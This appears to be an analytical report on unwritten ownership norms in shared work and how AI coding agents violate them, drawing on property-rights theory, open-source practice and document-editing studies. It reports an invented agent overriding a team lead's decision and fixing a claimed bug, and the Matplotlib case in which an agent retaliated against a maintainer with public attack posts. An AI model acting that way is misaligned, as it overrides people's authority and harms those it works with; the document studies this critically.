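# Teaching AI agents the unwritten ownership norms of collaborative work

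## What it means to own a task, a thread or a decision

An ownership norm is a shared expectation about who may act on a piece of work and what others must not do to it without that person's consent. People who work together usually know whose bug it is, who should answer a question and who gets to settle an argument, even when nobody has written it down. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now take part in this work by proposing code changes, editing shared documents and posting in team chats. They often break these norms while doing work that is technically correct.

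An invented team maintains a billing program. On Monday Marek comments "I'll take this" under a report that invoices round the tax wrongly. On Tuesday a coding agent that Ines has asked to tidy up a neighbouring file comes across the same bug and fixes it. That afternoon a new colleague asks Marek in the team chat why the currency table has two rate columns, and the agent posts a correct answer four seconds later. The month before, Joan, who leads the team, had lowered the limit on attempts at a failed card payment to three. On Tuesday evening the agent finds in the logs that a fifth attempt often succeeds, and it raises the limit to five.

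The agent had worked on Marek's task, spoken for him in a thread (a conversation on one subject) and overturned a decision that was Joan's to change. Each of these acts helps on its own, because the tax is right, the newcomer has an answer and more payments go through. But Marek had already written half of a different fix that also covered refunds. He would have asked the newcomer why she wanted to know, and would have learned that she was about to delete one of the columns. Joan had cut the limit because the bank had threatened by phone to charge for repeated attempts, and no log records that threat.

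### A relation, closed acts and a life cycle

The owner of a piece of work, in this sense, is the person or agent whom the group treats as entitled to act on it or decide about it. This is separate from legal ownership, so Marek can own a bug in code that belongs to the company. Similarly, Ines does not own everything her agent touches just because she runs the agent.

When someone owns a piece of work, certain acts are off limits to other people. While Marek owns the bug, nobody else should submit a fix, though anyone may read the report, add a way to reproduce the fault or ask how it is going. Which acts are off limits depends on the work. In the chat, nobody else was supposed to answer in Marek's place, though perhaps for only an hour. With Joan's limit, others were not supposed to change the number, but they could argue for a different one, and doing so was probably welcome. An agent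 that knows who the owner is but not which acts are off limits may overwrite Marek's work or withhold a useful comment because the bug "belongs" to him.

Ownership also has a life cycle. It begins with a claim, an act by which someone takes the work on, such as Marek's comment. The owner may later transfer the work to someone else, or the claim may lapse, meaning that it ends through inactivity, without a formal release. A lapse is hard to detect because nothing happens at the moment it occurs, and how long a silent claim lasts depends on convention. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) describes net fishers on Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, where a crew that has claimed a spot keeps it for the rest of the season. Even after the crew has moved its net elsewhere, no other crew may fish the empty spot without asking, although a newcomer who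 went by visible activity would think it was free.

Engineers have found a similar division useful. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot with both a record of who owns what and a set of rules about what ownership forbids.

### Rights that different people can hold

Schlager and Ostrom wrote about fisheries because they thought economists were using the term "common property" too broadly, for resources that a government owned, resources that a community defended and resources that nobody owned. They split ownership into five rights. The right-hand column below applies those rights to shared work.

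| Right | In a fishery | Nearest counterpart in shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the fishing ground | View the document, bug report or chat |
| Withdrawal | Take fish | Edit the text, fix the bug |
| Management | Regulate how others fish; improve the ground | Decide how others may work on it; restructure it |
| Exclusion | Decide who may enter | Decide who may view it or join in |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management or exclusion | Hand those powers over to someone else |

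Editing fits least well, because an editor adds something whereas a fisher takes something out, and Schlager and Ostrom count improving a resource as management. The main point still applies, which is that different people can hold these rights. A whole company may be able to view a design document, while four people may edit it, one of them may decide its structure, and only their manager may put somebody else in charge.

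In the fisheries that Schlager and Ostrom examined, people mostly held the rights cumulatively. An "authorized user" has access and withdrawal, a "claimant" also has management, a "proprietor" also has exclusion, and only an "owner" has all five. Teams use the word "owner" much more loosely. Marek can fix the bug and choose how to fix it, but he cannot keep colleagues from reading the report and may need Joan's agreement before he hands the bug to someone else, so on the fishery scale he is a claimant. "Squatters" rank below all four positions because they use a resource without any rights and cannot enforce a claim if challenged. An agent that writes "I'll take this" in a project whose members do not recognise claims by agents is in much the same position.

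Each of these rights implies a duty on others to observe it, which is another way of describing the closed acts. Schlager and Ostrom also separate the rights by level. Access and withdrawal are operational rights, which let their holders use the resource under existing rules. Management, exclusion and alienation are "collective-choice" rights, which let their holders decide what others will be allowed to do later. This distinction helps explain why Joan may be angrier than Marek. The agent took over a piece of Marek's work, but when it changed the payment limit, it decided how the program should behave, and the team had left that decision to Joan.

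### Why people keep to rules that nobody wrote

Ines had seen the tax bug too, and had ten free minutes. She left it alone. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains this kind of restraint through what people expect of one another. The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives exact conditions. Let *R* be a rule for situations of type *S*, and let *P* be a population. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

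1. They know that *R* exists and that it applies to situations of type *S*.
2. They prefer to follow *R* in those situations, provided they believe (a) that enough of *P* follows it, and (b) that enough of *P* expects them to follow it. Some people need a stronger version of (b), in which the others also want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

Here the rule *R* might be "do not fix a bug that someone else has claimed unless you have asked". Bicchieri requires *S* to be a situation of mixed motives, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Claimed bugs fit well enough, because whoever spots an easy fix gains by taking it, but everyone loses if nobody can rely on a claim.

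The preference in the second condition depends on what a person expects of others, and this distinguishes a norm from a habit. In Bicchieri's example of a habit, people brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. Ines, however, would stop respecting claims if she came to believe that her colleagues ignored them. Her own view of what people ought to do may matter less than her belief about what others think people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes the two, and on its reading of the evidence, often only the second affects behaviour. One colleague's opinion about good manners is therefore weak evidence of a team's norm.

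If conformity rests on expectations, violations do damage beyond the case at hand. Bicchieri argues that once an expectation fails, people go back to acting on their narrower interests. If agents regularly pick up bugs that others have claimed, a team's members could give up on claims altogether. That is a tentative inference, but Schlager and Ostrom describe a similar case. Fishers at Valença in Brazil had divided their estuary among different kinds of gear and drew lots for the order in which they used each spot. The government then arranged loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, so wealthier locals bought the nets and hired men who had never fished before. Fighting broke out, the old arrangement collapsed, and overfishing followed until the fishers abandoned the estuary. The newcomers wanted the fish for themselves, and an agent has no comparable stake in Marek's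 bug, but both cases involve a capable newcomer who does not know the local rules.

Those rules are hard to learn by watching. Many ownership norms are restraint rules, which people keep by not acting or by leaving a step to someone else. Bicchieri points out that when a behaviour is prohibited, an observer does not see it, and cannot tell from its absence alone whether a rule or something else explains it. People often learn such rules by trial and error, as they do when living abroad. Asking people about their norms may not help much either, because they follow norms automatically and tend to notice their own expectations only when someone violates them.

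Sanctions, the reactions that mark an act as a violation, are a better clue. In a software project, someone might rebuke the violator or reverse the change. But Bicchieri notes that groups may not enforce a social norm at all, so silence after the agent's fix would not prove that Marek was content with it.

### Permission and standing

Much of the evidence about agents in teams comes from software projects on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. A project there keeps a public list of issues, each describing a bug or a wanted feature. Someone who wants to change the code edits a separate copy or branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, collaborators then discuss the proposal line by line, automated checks run the tests, the contributor revises the code, and somebody merges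 it. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, but only the people called maintainers have the right to accept it.

GitHub enforces some of this and leaves the rest to courtesy. According to GitHub, assignees "clarify who is working on specific issues". Anyone with write access can assign up to ten people to an issue. An assignment displays their names but does not stop a colleague from fixing the bug. Similarly, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with push access (the technical ability to change the project's code) can complete a merge.

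Suppose Joan has given an agent write access so that it can merge routine updates to outside libraries. Marek has an open pull request. The tests pass, and GitHub would let the agent merge it. But a colleague asked yesterday whether the change would break old invoices, and Marek has not replied. Everybody on the team would wait. The agent has permission, in that the software will carry out its command, but it lacks standing, because the group does not accept that this agent may take this step with this piece of work. A person can also have standing without permission. For example, the company's accountant may have the final say on the wording of invoices but no GitHub account.

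Lobster fishers in Maine have long lived with the same gap. Schlager and Ostrom describe how the state licensed people to fish along the coast, while the fishers of each harbour treated the nearby grounds as theirs and cut loose outsiders' traps, even if the outsiders had licences. A study of three well-defended grounds and three with porous boundaries found about 60 percent more lobsters per trap in the defended ones. Six grounds are few, and they may have differed in other ways, but the unofficial boundaries clearly mattered in practice.

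Written rules differ from both norms and permissions. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules, and Schlager and Ostrom argue that passing a law does not establish a rule unless people also enforce it. A contributor guide may tell everyone to ask before starting on an issue, while in practice nobody asks before correcting a spelling mistake. An agent with only the guide would misjudge what the project's members expect.

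### What an agent can see of a team

The agents in this report run on large language models, which produce text in response to text. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the agent reaches a stopping condition. The earlier steps serve as short-term memory. To keep anything for longer, the agent needs extra tools, such as a store of notes.

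An agent of this kind knows about a team only from its instructions, the material it has opened and whatever else the surrounding software supplies. It would see Marek's "I'll take this" only if it opened the issue or the software supplied it, and Ines's request for a tidier file gave it little reason to look. Joan's telephone call with the bank left no record for the agent to find.

The usual way to give coding agents more context is through instruction files, which are text files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tell agents how to behave in a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, which its website compares to a README, the introductory file that projects write for human readers. According to *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex load these files at the start of a session and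 keep them in context while they plan and make changes. An instruction file would be a natural place to write down who owns what.

Few projects use their agent instruction files to set out ownership. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sorted the sections of 3,387 such files into sixteen subjects. Ownership and contacts came last, appearing in an average of 18.8 percent of files across four file formats, against 71 percent for instructions on building and running the program. Lists of dos and don'ts appeared in 81.2 percent of files on average, and some of those may well contain restraint rules. Even a section that names a responsible team may not tell an agent what it must not do. Adding an ownership section is easy. When Shanto and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a checklist of the sixteen subjects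 and little more than a short summary of each project, it put an ownership section into all 62 files it generated. As they point out, the presence of a section does not establish that it identifies the right owners.

### Models built for one user

Even with a good instruction file, a model has been trained mainly to serve one person at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to both the training data and the training objective. Training examples normally have a single role for "the user", and when several people talk to a model, the software usually puts all their messages under that role, with each sender's name in front. Later training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, typically reduces those preferences to a single score. In economic terms, the model has one principal, a person whose instructions and interests it is meant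 to serve. The paper goes on to model the case of several principals.

Ownership fits badly into this setup because it concerns someone other than the person giving the instructions. If a rating reflects only whether Ines got what she asked for, a bug fix that wastes Marek's morning scores as well as one that doesn't, and may score higher for being thorough. A capable model can still detect from the text that Marek claimed the bug, but this kind of training does little to make it treat his claim as a limit on what it may do for Ines.

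Conventions for instruction files set the same priority. According to the AGENTS.md website, when instructions conflict, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and the user's explicit requests in the chat override everything. Joan could add a line telling agents to leave claimed issues alone, but if Ines then typed "fix every bug you find, claimed or not", her request would override it, and Marek would have no say.

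## How tasks are claimed and given up in open-source projects

Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so each task leaves a public record from the day someone reports it. Projects differ on what counts as claiming a task and on how long a claim lasts when the person who made it posts no updates. Newcomers and AI agents have to find out both.

### Offering and claiming a task

An open issue is not always an invitation to start work, since it may be a report that no maintainer has checked or an idea that the project will turn down. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026), who maintains the all-contributors project, describes banning an account that was clearly run by an agent. Within hours, the account had submitted dozens of pull requests for issues that nobody had yet judged worth doing.

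Labels make an offer clearer. Many projects use "good first issue" for tasks that suit newcomers. In May 2024, Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, described the label this way on its *Issues* page: "Open a pull request against these issues if there are no active ones!"

The most formal way to claim a task is assignment. Maintainers can assign an issue to an outsider who has commented on it, so "I'd like to work on this" often serves as a request for assignment. *A Preliminary Study on the Assignment of GitHub Issues to Issue Commenters* (Mumtaz, 2022) examined how this practice relates to "social smells", a term for unhealthy patterns of communication and cooperation in a software community. Even a clear association would not show which came first, since well-run projects may answer their commenters more often.

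In other projects, a comment is enough to claim a task, as it was for Marek and his tax bug. A contributor can also open a draft pull request, which GitHub marks as unfinished. A draft takes more effort than a comment, but it lets everyone else see which approach the contributor has chosen.

According to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, contributors claim an issue by opening a pull request, and "there is no other assignment mechanism". Marek's "I'll take this" would not have claimed the issue there. The guide allows other people to review the claimant's code, comment on it or ask to collaborate, but maintainers may close a rival pull request as a duplicate.

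### Cookie licking

When someone claims a task and then doesn't do it, open-source contributors call it "cookie licking", after the child who licks the last cookie so that nobody else will want it. Few contributors do it on purpose. A student might volunteer to fix an issue, get busy when the term starts, and leave it untouched for four months, while everybody else stays away because it's already claimed. The damage is hard to notice because the people who would have done the work never offer to.

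The simplest remedy is for a maintainer to ask whether the claimant is still working on the issue, and to remove the assignment if they do not reply. Some projects use a bot that posts a reminder after a fixed period of inactivity and later removes the assignment. Others try to prevent accidental claims when advertising work. Apache Airflow, for example, sends messages headed "CONTRIBUTION OPPORTUNITY" to its developers' mailing list, so that a person who describes a task does not seem to be claiming it.

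Matplotlib's rule makes empty claims less likely, because contributors must produce some code before they can claim an issue. But two people may work on the same issue for days before either has anything to submit. Pull requests can also stall. Under Matplotlib's guide, a contributor may replace a pull request whose author is unresponsive if it is only an outline, is unlikely to work or has stalled. The contributor can hardly know that the author is unresponsive without asking first. The guide does not give a number of days, so the contributor must judge whether a claim is still active when its author is silent.

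Opening a pull request worked as a way to claim a task partly because it took effort. An agent can open one in minutes, so claiming a task this way becomes almost as easy as leaving a comment. Someone who points an agent at a project's issue list can therefore claim many tasks in an afternoon and keep other contributors from taking them, particularly if nobody stays around to answer the reviewers.

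### Founding, handing over and adopting a project

Whole projects also pass from one owner to another, under older customs. Raymond (1998) began *Homesteading the Noosphere* by observing that open-source licences let anyone modify the code and pass it on, yet programmers behave as if projects have owners. He defines the owner as the person whom the community recognises as having the exclusive right to distribute modified versions.

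A programmer can come to own an open-source project by founding it, receiving it from the previous owner, or adopting it after the owner has disappeared. Raymond compared these customs to John Locke's theory of land, in which people come to own unclaimed ground by working it, can transfer their title, and may lose it if they abandon the ground.

Adopting an apparently abandoned project takes the most care. The would-be owner first tries to find the previous one, then announces where users will see it that the project looks abandoned and that a takeover is planned. The would-be owner then waits, preferably posting further notices. Anyone who turns out to have already been working on the project has the better claim. In *Ownership and Open Source*, a section of the same essay, Raymond adds that a more visible effort to reach the previous owner strengthens the claim if no answer comes. Even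 so, adoption is "less secure than being passed the baton", and the new owner becomes fully legitimate only after making substantial improvements in view of the users.

An agent could search for an address, post the notices and wait, but it could not supply the users' acceptance, which finally settles the claim.

Raymond, who had watched these customs for twenty years, thought most hackers followed them without being fully aware of it. This lack of awareness, which Bicchieri's account of norms would lead us to expect, helps explain why the customs went unwritten for so long. Package registries, the services from which programmers download shared code, have since turned some of the customs into procedures. According to *How Open Source Projects Change Hands*, an author on CPAN, the registry for the language Perl, can list a made-up user called ADOPTME as owner to show that a module needs a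 new owner. A maintainer at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, can file a "Request For Adoption" and keep working until a successor appears. At RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby, a scheme was proposed in 2014 and working by 2021. Elsewhere, a maintainer may only add a line such as "looking for maintainers" to the README. No tooling reads that line, but a language model can if it opens the file.

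### Code ownership and defects

These customs prevent conflict, but that does not show that they produce better software. The best-known study of a related effect is *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), in which Christian Bird and colleagues examined the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They measured the strength of a component's ownership by the share of changes its main contributor had made, and counted anyone who had made less than 5 percent of the changes as a minor contributor. Components with many minor contributors tended to have more failures before and after release, even when the researchers accounted for size, complexity and the amount of recent change.

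Michaela Greiler, Kim Herzig and Jacek Czerwonka repeated the work in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), studying individual files and directories in four Microsoft products. They again found that ownership and quality were correlated. The link looks less certain outside Microsoft. A 2014 replication by Matthieu Foucault and colleagues found only a weak relationship in seven open-source Java projects, where module size mattered more.

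Correlations like these cannot show that outsiders cause defects. A badly designed component may break often and attract many minor contributors who each fix one thing. Teams may also give their most stable components to a single developer because these components need little attention.

These studies are also hard to use in defense of ownership norms because they record who changed the code, but not whether that person asked the owner first. An agent making its first change to a file would count as a minor contributor, but data from 2011 and 2015 cannot show whether it carries the same risk as a human who barely knows the file.

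### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent clashed with Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, over a small gain in speed. Shambaugh had found that the library could run slightly faster if it stopped using `column_stack`, a function from NumPy, the numerical library beneath it. `column_stack` interleaves the numbers from several lists in memory, but copying each list as a block with `vstack` and transposing the result gives the same table faster. Shambaugh wrote this up as a good first issue to give a new programmer an easy way into the project. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing the problem and running the benchmarks took longer than making the change would have.

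On 10 February an agent named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate accounts and tools for long periods by itself. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost at once because the replacement does not work when the lists have different dimensions. It then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the checks passed. The post ended with a plan to look for more good first issues.

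Shambaugh closed the pull request without reviewing the code. He noted in a comment that the contributor's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that, according to the discussion under the issue, "this issue is intended for human contributors".

The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier contributions and published a post that accused him of gatekeeping. It linked to the post under the closed pull request with the words "Judge the code, not the coder." A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), blamed the closure on "ego and insecurity" and complained that Matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36 percent speed-up, which cut a test operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Its list of lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

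The percentages come from different pieces of code, so comparing them reveals little about which change was worth more. Even a faster fix does not entitle anyone to a task that the maintainers are keeping for someone else. Shambaugh replied in the thread that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should first have asked for an explanation. The agent later published an apology. In a passage quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, it promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The maintainers locked the thread as the dispute spread, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

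After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain depended too much on the machine and was not worth the trouble, so Matplotlib would not have merged the change from anyone. One reader objected, in a comment on Shambaugh's post, that a human newcomer would then have wasted the same effort, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on its merits. This is a fair complaint about the issue, but a newcomer whose pull request fails still learns how the project reviews code and gets to know the reviewers, and the maintainers had set the task aside for that purpose. A technical rejection would also have suggested to the agent that a better patch might be welcome.

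### What Matplotlib had written down

Matplotlib changed its contributing guide around the time of the case, so the apology is only partly right to suggest that the agent could have avoided the conflict by reading the project's policies. The guide of 21 November 2025 survives in a stored copy. Golin (2026) included the clause on agents in a message of 23 February 2026 proposing that another project, NuttX, adopt Matplotlib's AI policy.

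| Date | Good first issues | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | "Particularly suited for new contributors", with no mention of AI | No ban on agents, but a ban on posting AI output as comments and a warning about low-value AI contributions |
| 23 February 2026 | Outside the policy Golin quoted | A ban on posting AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents |
| June 2026 | For newcomers with a genuine interest; maintainers close AI-generated pull requests | A ban on agents interacting directly with the project |

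Matplotlib therefore added the ban on agents sometime in the three months between the first two dates, either before or after 10 February. In the thread, Shambaugh told the agent that the contributing guide or the comments on the issue would have led it to the right conclusion. Even the November guide should have made an attentive reader hesitate, because it required contributors to understand their changes fully and described feeding input to an AI and posting the result as "not of value to the project".

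The November guide did not include the narrower rule that good first issues were for humans. Shambaugh's closing comment cited the discussion under the issue as the source of that rule. An agent that read only the guide and the label would have seen a task for new contributors, and this was the agent's first contribution. Nobody had needed to specify "human" in the guide or label when every newcomer was one. The agent also claimed the issue correctly by opening a pull request, the only way Matplotlib's rules allowed people to claim it. But it was not eligible to take the issue because it was not human, and writing better code could not have changed that.

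### The operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* reproduces the operator's account, which describes the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was told to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and claimed to have told the agent only that it "should act more professional" after the criticism began. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh and notes that the agent stayed online for six days after the attack.

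The operator also published the agent's personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and to try to work things out before asking. It contained no instructions to attack people. The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* reconstructs 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an agent. Willison (2026), in a note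 on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is also trivial. By the operator's account, the agent had little reason to check with anyone before answering a maintainer.

### Duplicate pull requests

Most agents that interfere with other people's work do so less dramatically. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) collected 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Maintainers had merged about 71 percent of them. The researchers then worked out by hand why 600 of the rejected ones, spread across the five agents, had failed.

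Two of the researchers labelled 50 pull requests separately. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed their differences, revised the categories and labelled 50 more. Kappa for the full hundred was then 0.91. Each then labelled another 250 alone.

Of the 600 rejected agent pull requests in the sample, the largest group, 228, had closed without any meaningful human response. The second largest was duplicates, with 142, or 23 percent of the sample, compared with 99 that failed automated tests or builds. Excluding the 228 and another 38 that had disappeared from GitHub, the researchers could find a reason for each rejection, and duplicates made up more than 42 percent of these. The sample was balanced between agents, so these shares are not estimates for all rejected agent work. If rejections were proportional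 to submissions, nearly two-thirds of that work would come from OpenAI Codex.

It would be easy to read the 142 as 142 broken ownership norms. The definition does not support that. Ehsani and colleagues counted a pull request as a duplicate if the work already existed in another one and a maintainer explicitly referred to it. Several different histories fit:

- A contributor had an active pull request, and the agent found it and submitted a competing one anyway. This breaks an ownership norm.
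- The same pull request was there, but the agent never looked. The owner suffers the same loss, though the cause is a missing search.
- The agent was first, and a maintainer later folded its change into a larger one. One of the study's examples reads "Superseded by PR #715 which consolidates all GFQL code changes into a single PR". Here the agent may have done nothing wrong.
- One person set several agents on the same task and kept the best result, so nobody else's claim was involved.

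Where a project tells contributors to search first, as Matplotlib does, the second case also breaks a rule, but of a different kind. "Check for existing pull requests" adds a step that a developer can build into an agent's routine. "Leave it alone if someone has claimed it" requires restraint, even after the search has succeeded. Without that restraint, an agent that searches perfectly would still produce the first case every time.

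To tell these histories apart, a researcher would need to know which pull request came first, who submitted each one, and whether the agent had looked at the earlier one before starting work. The count also misses some violations. If Marek has claimed a bug in a comment but not yet submitted code, an agent that fixes it creates no duplicate pull request. And because the study covers only agents, it does not show whether humans duplicate work less often.

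Some duplicates come from agents that start at about the same time. Tim Saucer, who works on the database query engine Apache DataFusion, received three AI-written pull requests for the same problem in one day. This could have happened without any contributor ignoring a visible claim. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) complains instead about the time he spent working out whether any human had checked the pull requests.

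### Whose agents may do the work

Saucer, who uses coding agents himself, writes that reviewers' time has always been the scarce resource in DataFusion. He says of an issue that a stranger has passed to an agent, "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily." A contributor who does only this has done the easy part and left the maintainer to review the result. Drupal, a system for building websites, has a similar rule about credit for contributions. Under that rule, people should not open issues that the maintainer's existing automation could resolve, unless the maintainer has asked for help.

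Wasser reports a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference in 2026, in which they talked more about people than about time. Many enjoy helping a newcomer get a first fix accepted, and they lose that when the newcomer is an agent or merely relays an agent's output. They also described "karma farming", in which someone opens many pull requests on well-known projects to improve a GitHub profile. One maintainer redid small fixes by hand to avoid crediting the bot that had proposed them. Raymond's essay helps explain this reaction. It describes open source as a gift culture, in which people earn prestige by giving away time and skill, and a bot's fix takes very little of its sender's time or skill. Fifteen people are too few to represent maintainers in general, and their views ranged from refusing AI tools altogether to adopting them fully.

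Projects have responded with different rules about who may take which task. Mypy, a tool that checks Python programs for errors, is neutral about AI assistance in general but closes pull requests from new contributors if they are mostly written by a model. A participant in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* quotes mypy's explanation that the project wants long-term contributors who understand the code. A guideline for UltraPlot, another charting library, reserves good first issues for humans and welcomes AI assistance on the rest if contributors disclose it and can explain their changes. The programmer Will McGugan accepts AI-generated pull requests under written conditions. In *AI PR policy*, he proposes putting such conditions in a file called AI_POLICY.md, hoping that agents will read it before submitting anything.

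A few projects have gone further and stopped taking code from outsiders. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, and tldraw refuse all outside pull requests, partly because AI tools write most of them. Flue automatically closes each one and turns it into an issue or a discussion, and its maintainers' agents can then write the code. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, outsiders keep access to the project but can no longer contribute edits. This protects the maintainers' time but also shuts out the human newcomer for whom Shambaugh wrote his issue. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that the team was still working out how to bring people on.

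There is still a good case for letting agents work on neglected issues. By late June 2026 the AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes, with a human making the final merge. Four weeks later these agents were writing 25 to 35 percent of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70 to 80 percent of its issues. For five years Astro, a framework for building websites, had received issues faster than its team could handle them, and Schott, its creator, credits a similar system with reversing this. An issue can be closed without being fixed, but users had been waiting, and no contributor loses anything when an agent fixes a bug that nobody else wanted to work on.

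In both projects, though, the maintainers ran the agents. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says that the team comes to trust a particular agent setup after seeing it repeatedly fix a certain kind of bug, and that the team has no such history with a stranger's agent. The maintainers also know why an issue is still open. To an outsider's agent, an old issue with no assignee or pull request could be a forgotten bug, a feature the project does not want, or a task someone is saving for a beginner.

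## How teams treat parts of a shared document as someone's own

Most shared documents, unlike issue lists, have no place for the name of whoever is working on each part. Anyone with editing rights can change any sentence, even in a paragraph that Joan spent a week on. People still behave as if parts of the text belong to someone. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through software, call this behaviour territoriality. Thom-Santelli (2009), in *Expressing Territoriality in Collaborative Activity*, defines it as "the expression of ownership towards an object" and gives marking, control and defence as typical forms. Joan might mark a section by putting her initials beside the heading, and defend it by undoing changes she did not ask for.

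A team member can defend a section of a shared document that the rest of the team does not treat as hers. An agent therefore learns more about who owns the section from whether colleagues defer to her than from how firmly she objects to changes.

### Wikipedia's maintainers

Wikipedia has a policy that nobody owns an article, however much of it they wrote. Some editors look after particular articles anyway, and a notice called "maintained" let them announce it on an article's discussion page. For *What's mine is mine* (2009), Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay searched a full copy of the encyclopedia and found the notice on about 1,100 pages. They interviewed 15 of the editors who used it, for about an hour each.

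These editors were territorial despite the policy. Thom-Santelli and colleagues report that the editors used existing Wikipedia features in new ways to signal ownership, draw boundaries and assert control for the sake of quality. Territoriality may help Wikipedia keep people with expertise, but it may also discourage newcomers. The interviews cannot measure either effect. All 15 editors had used the notice, so they were probably more territorial than most and unlikely to represent newcomers who had given up.

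The policy and the notice are compatible if the notice identifies a person worth consulting who has no right to refuse. An agent that knew only the policy would treat every article as equally open, while one that knew only the notice might think the maintainer has a veto, which the policy rules out. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, a maintainer may do a good deal of managing but has no right of exclusion.

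People who know a subject well may also judge other people's additions more harshly. In a museum gallery, Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2010) had experts and novices label parts of the collection with a shared mobile system. The experts felt more ownership of their contributions and were more likely to judge other people's negatively, though they may have spotted more mistakes. If an expert removed an agent's edit, the agent would have trouble telling whether the edit was wrong or merely unwelcome.

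### Edits and comments between co-authors

Wikipedia editors are often strangers to each other, but co-authors of a report or paper usually have to keep working together, so they also have to consider how an edit affects their relationship. Birnholtz, Steinhardt and Pavese illustrate this in *Write Here, Write Now!* (2013) with two fictional authors, Alex and Chris. Alex drafts a literature review and Chris edits it. Alex can see in the revision history exactly what changed and when, and is upset to find so many small, picky changes to things that seemed important to the character of the text.

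The story combines real situations from *Tracking Changes in Collaborative Writing*, a 2012 study by Jeremy Birnholtz and Steven Ibara. According to a summary by Birnholtz and colleagues, writers considered how a co-author would interpret an edit before making it. Some held back from changes that might offend, and others added an explanation to soften them. Researchers call this kind of effort group maintenance, which means keeping a group on good enough terms to do the next job together.

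The 2013 paper tested how communication relates to these relationships. The researchers recruited 65 pairs of strangers at an American university and kept 50 after removing people who had not followed instructions. Each student spent ten minutes writing one side of an argument about who owned photographs a monkey took with a photographer's camera. The partners then had ten minutes to edit or comment on each other's essays, followed by 15 minutes to write a joint summary. Thirty pairs could use chat, comments and the revision history, and the other twenty were told not to.

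Communication was associated with better relations between partners only when they wrote together at the same time. When they edited and commented separately, it could be associated with worse relations. The students were about twenty years old, had never met and had little reason to care about working together again, so colleagues might react differently. Still, agents do much of their editing while the author is busy elsewhere, and the experiment gives little reason to assume that a courteous note will make an unwelcome change acceptable.

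Co-authors use comments to show respect. *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing* (Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard, 2019) draws on 23 interviews with 32 university researchers and students about texts they had written with others, and on the revision histories of some of the documents. Larsen-Ledet (2019) summarises the findings in *Understanding and Supporting Collaborative Academic Writing as a Fragmented Process*. Whoever first writes a passage gains what she calls local expertise, a particular skill in finding their way around that part of the text. Co-authors respect this expertise in others and expect the same in return. Many put new wording in a comment instead of changing a colleague's sentence, so the original writer stays in control and can reject it.

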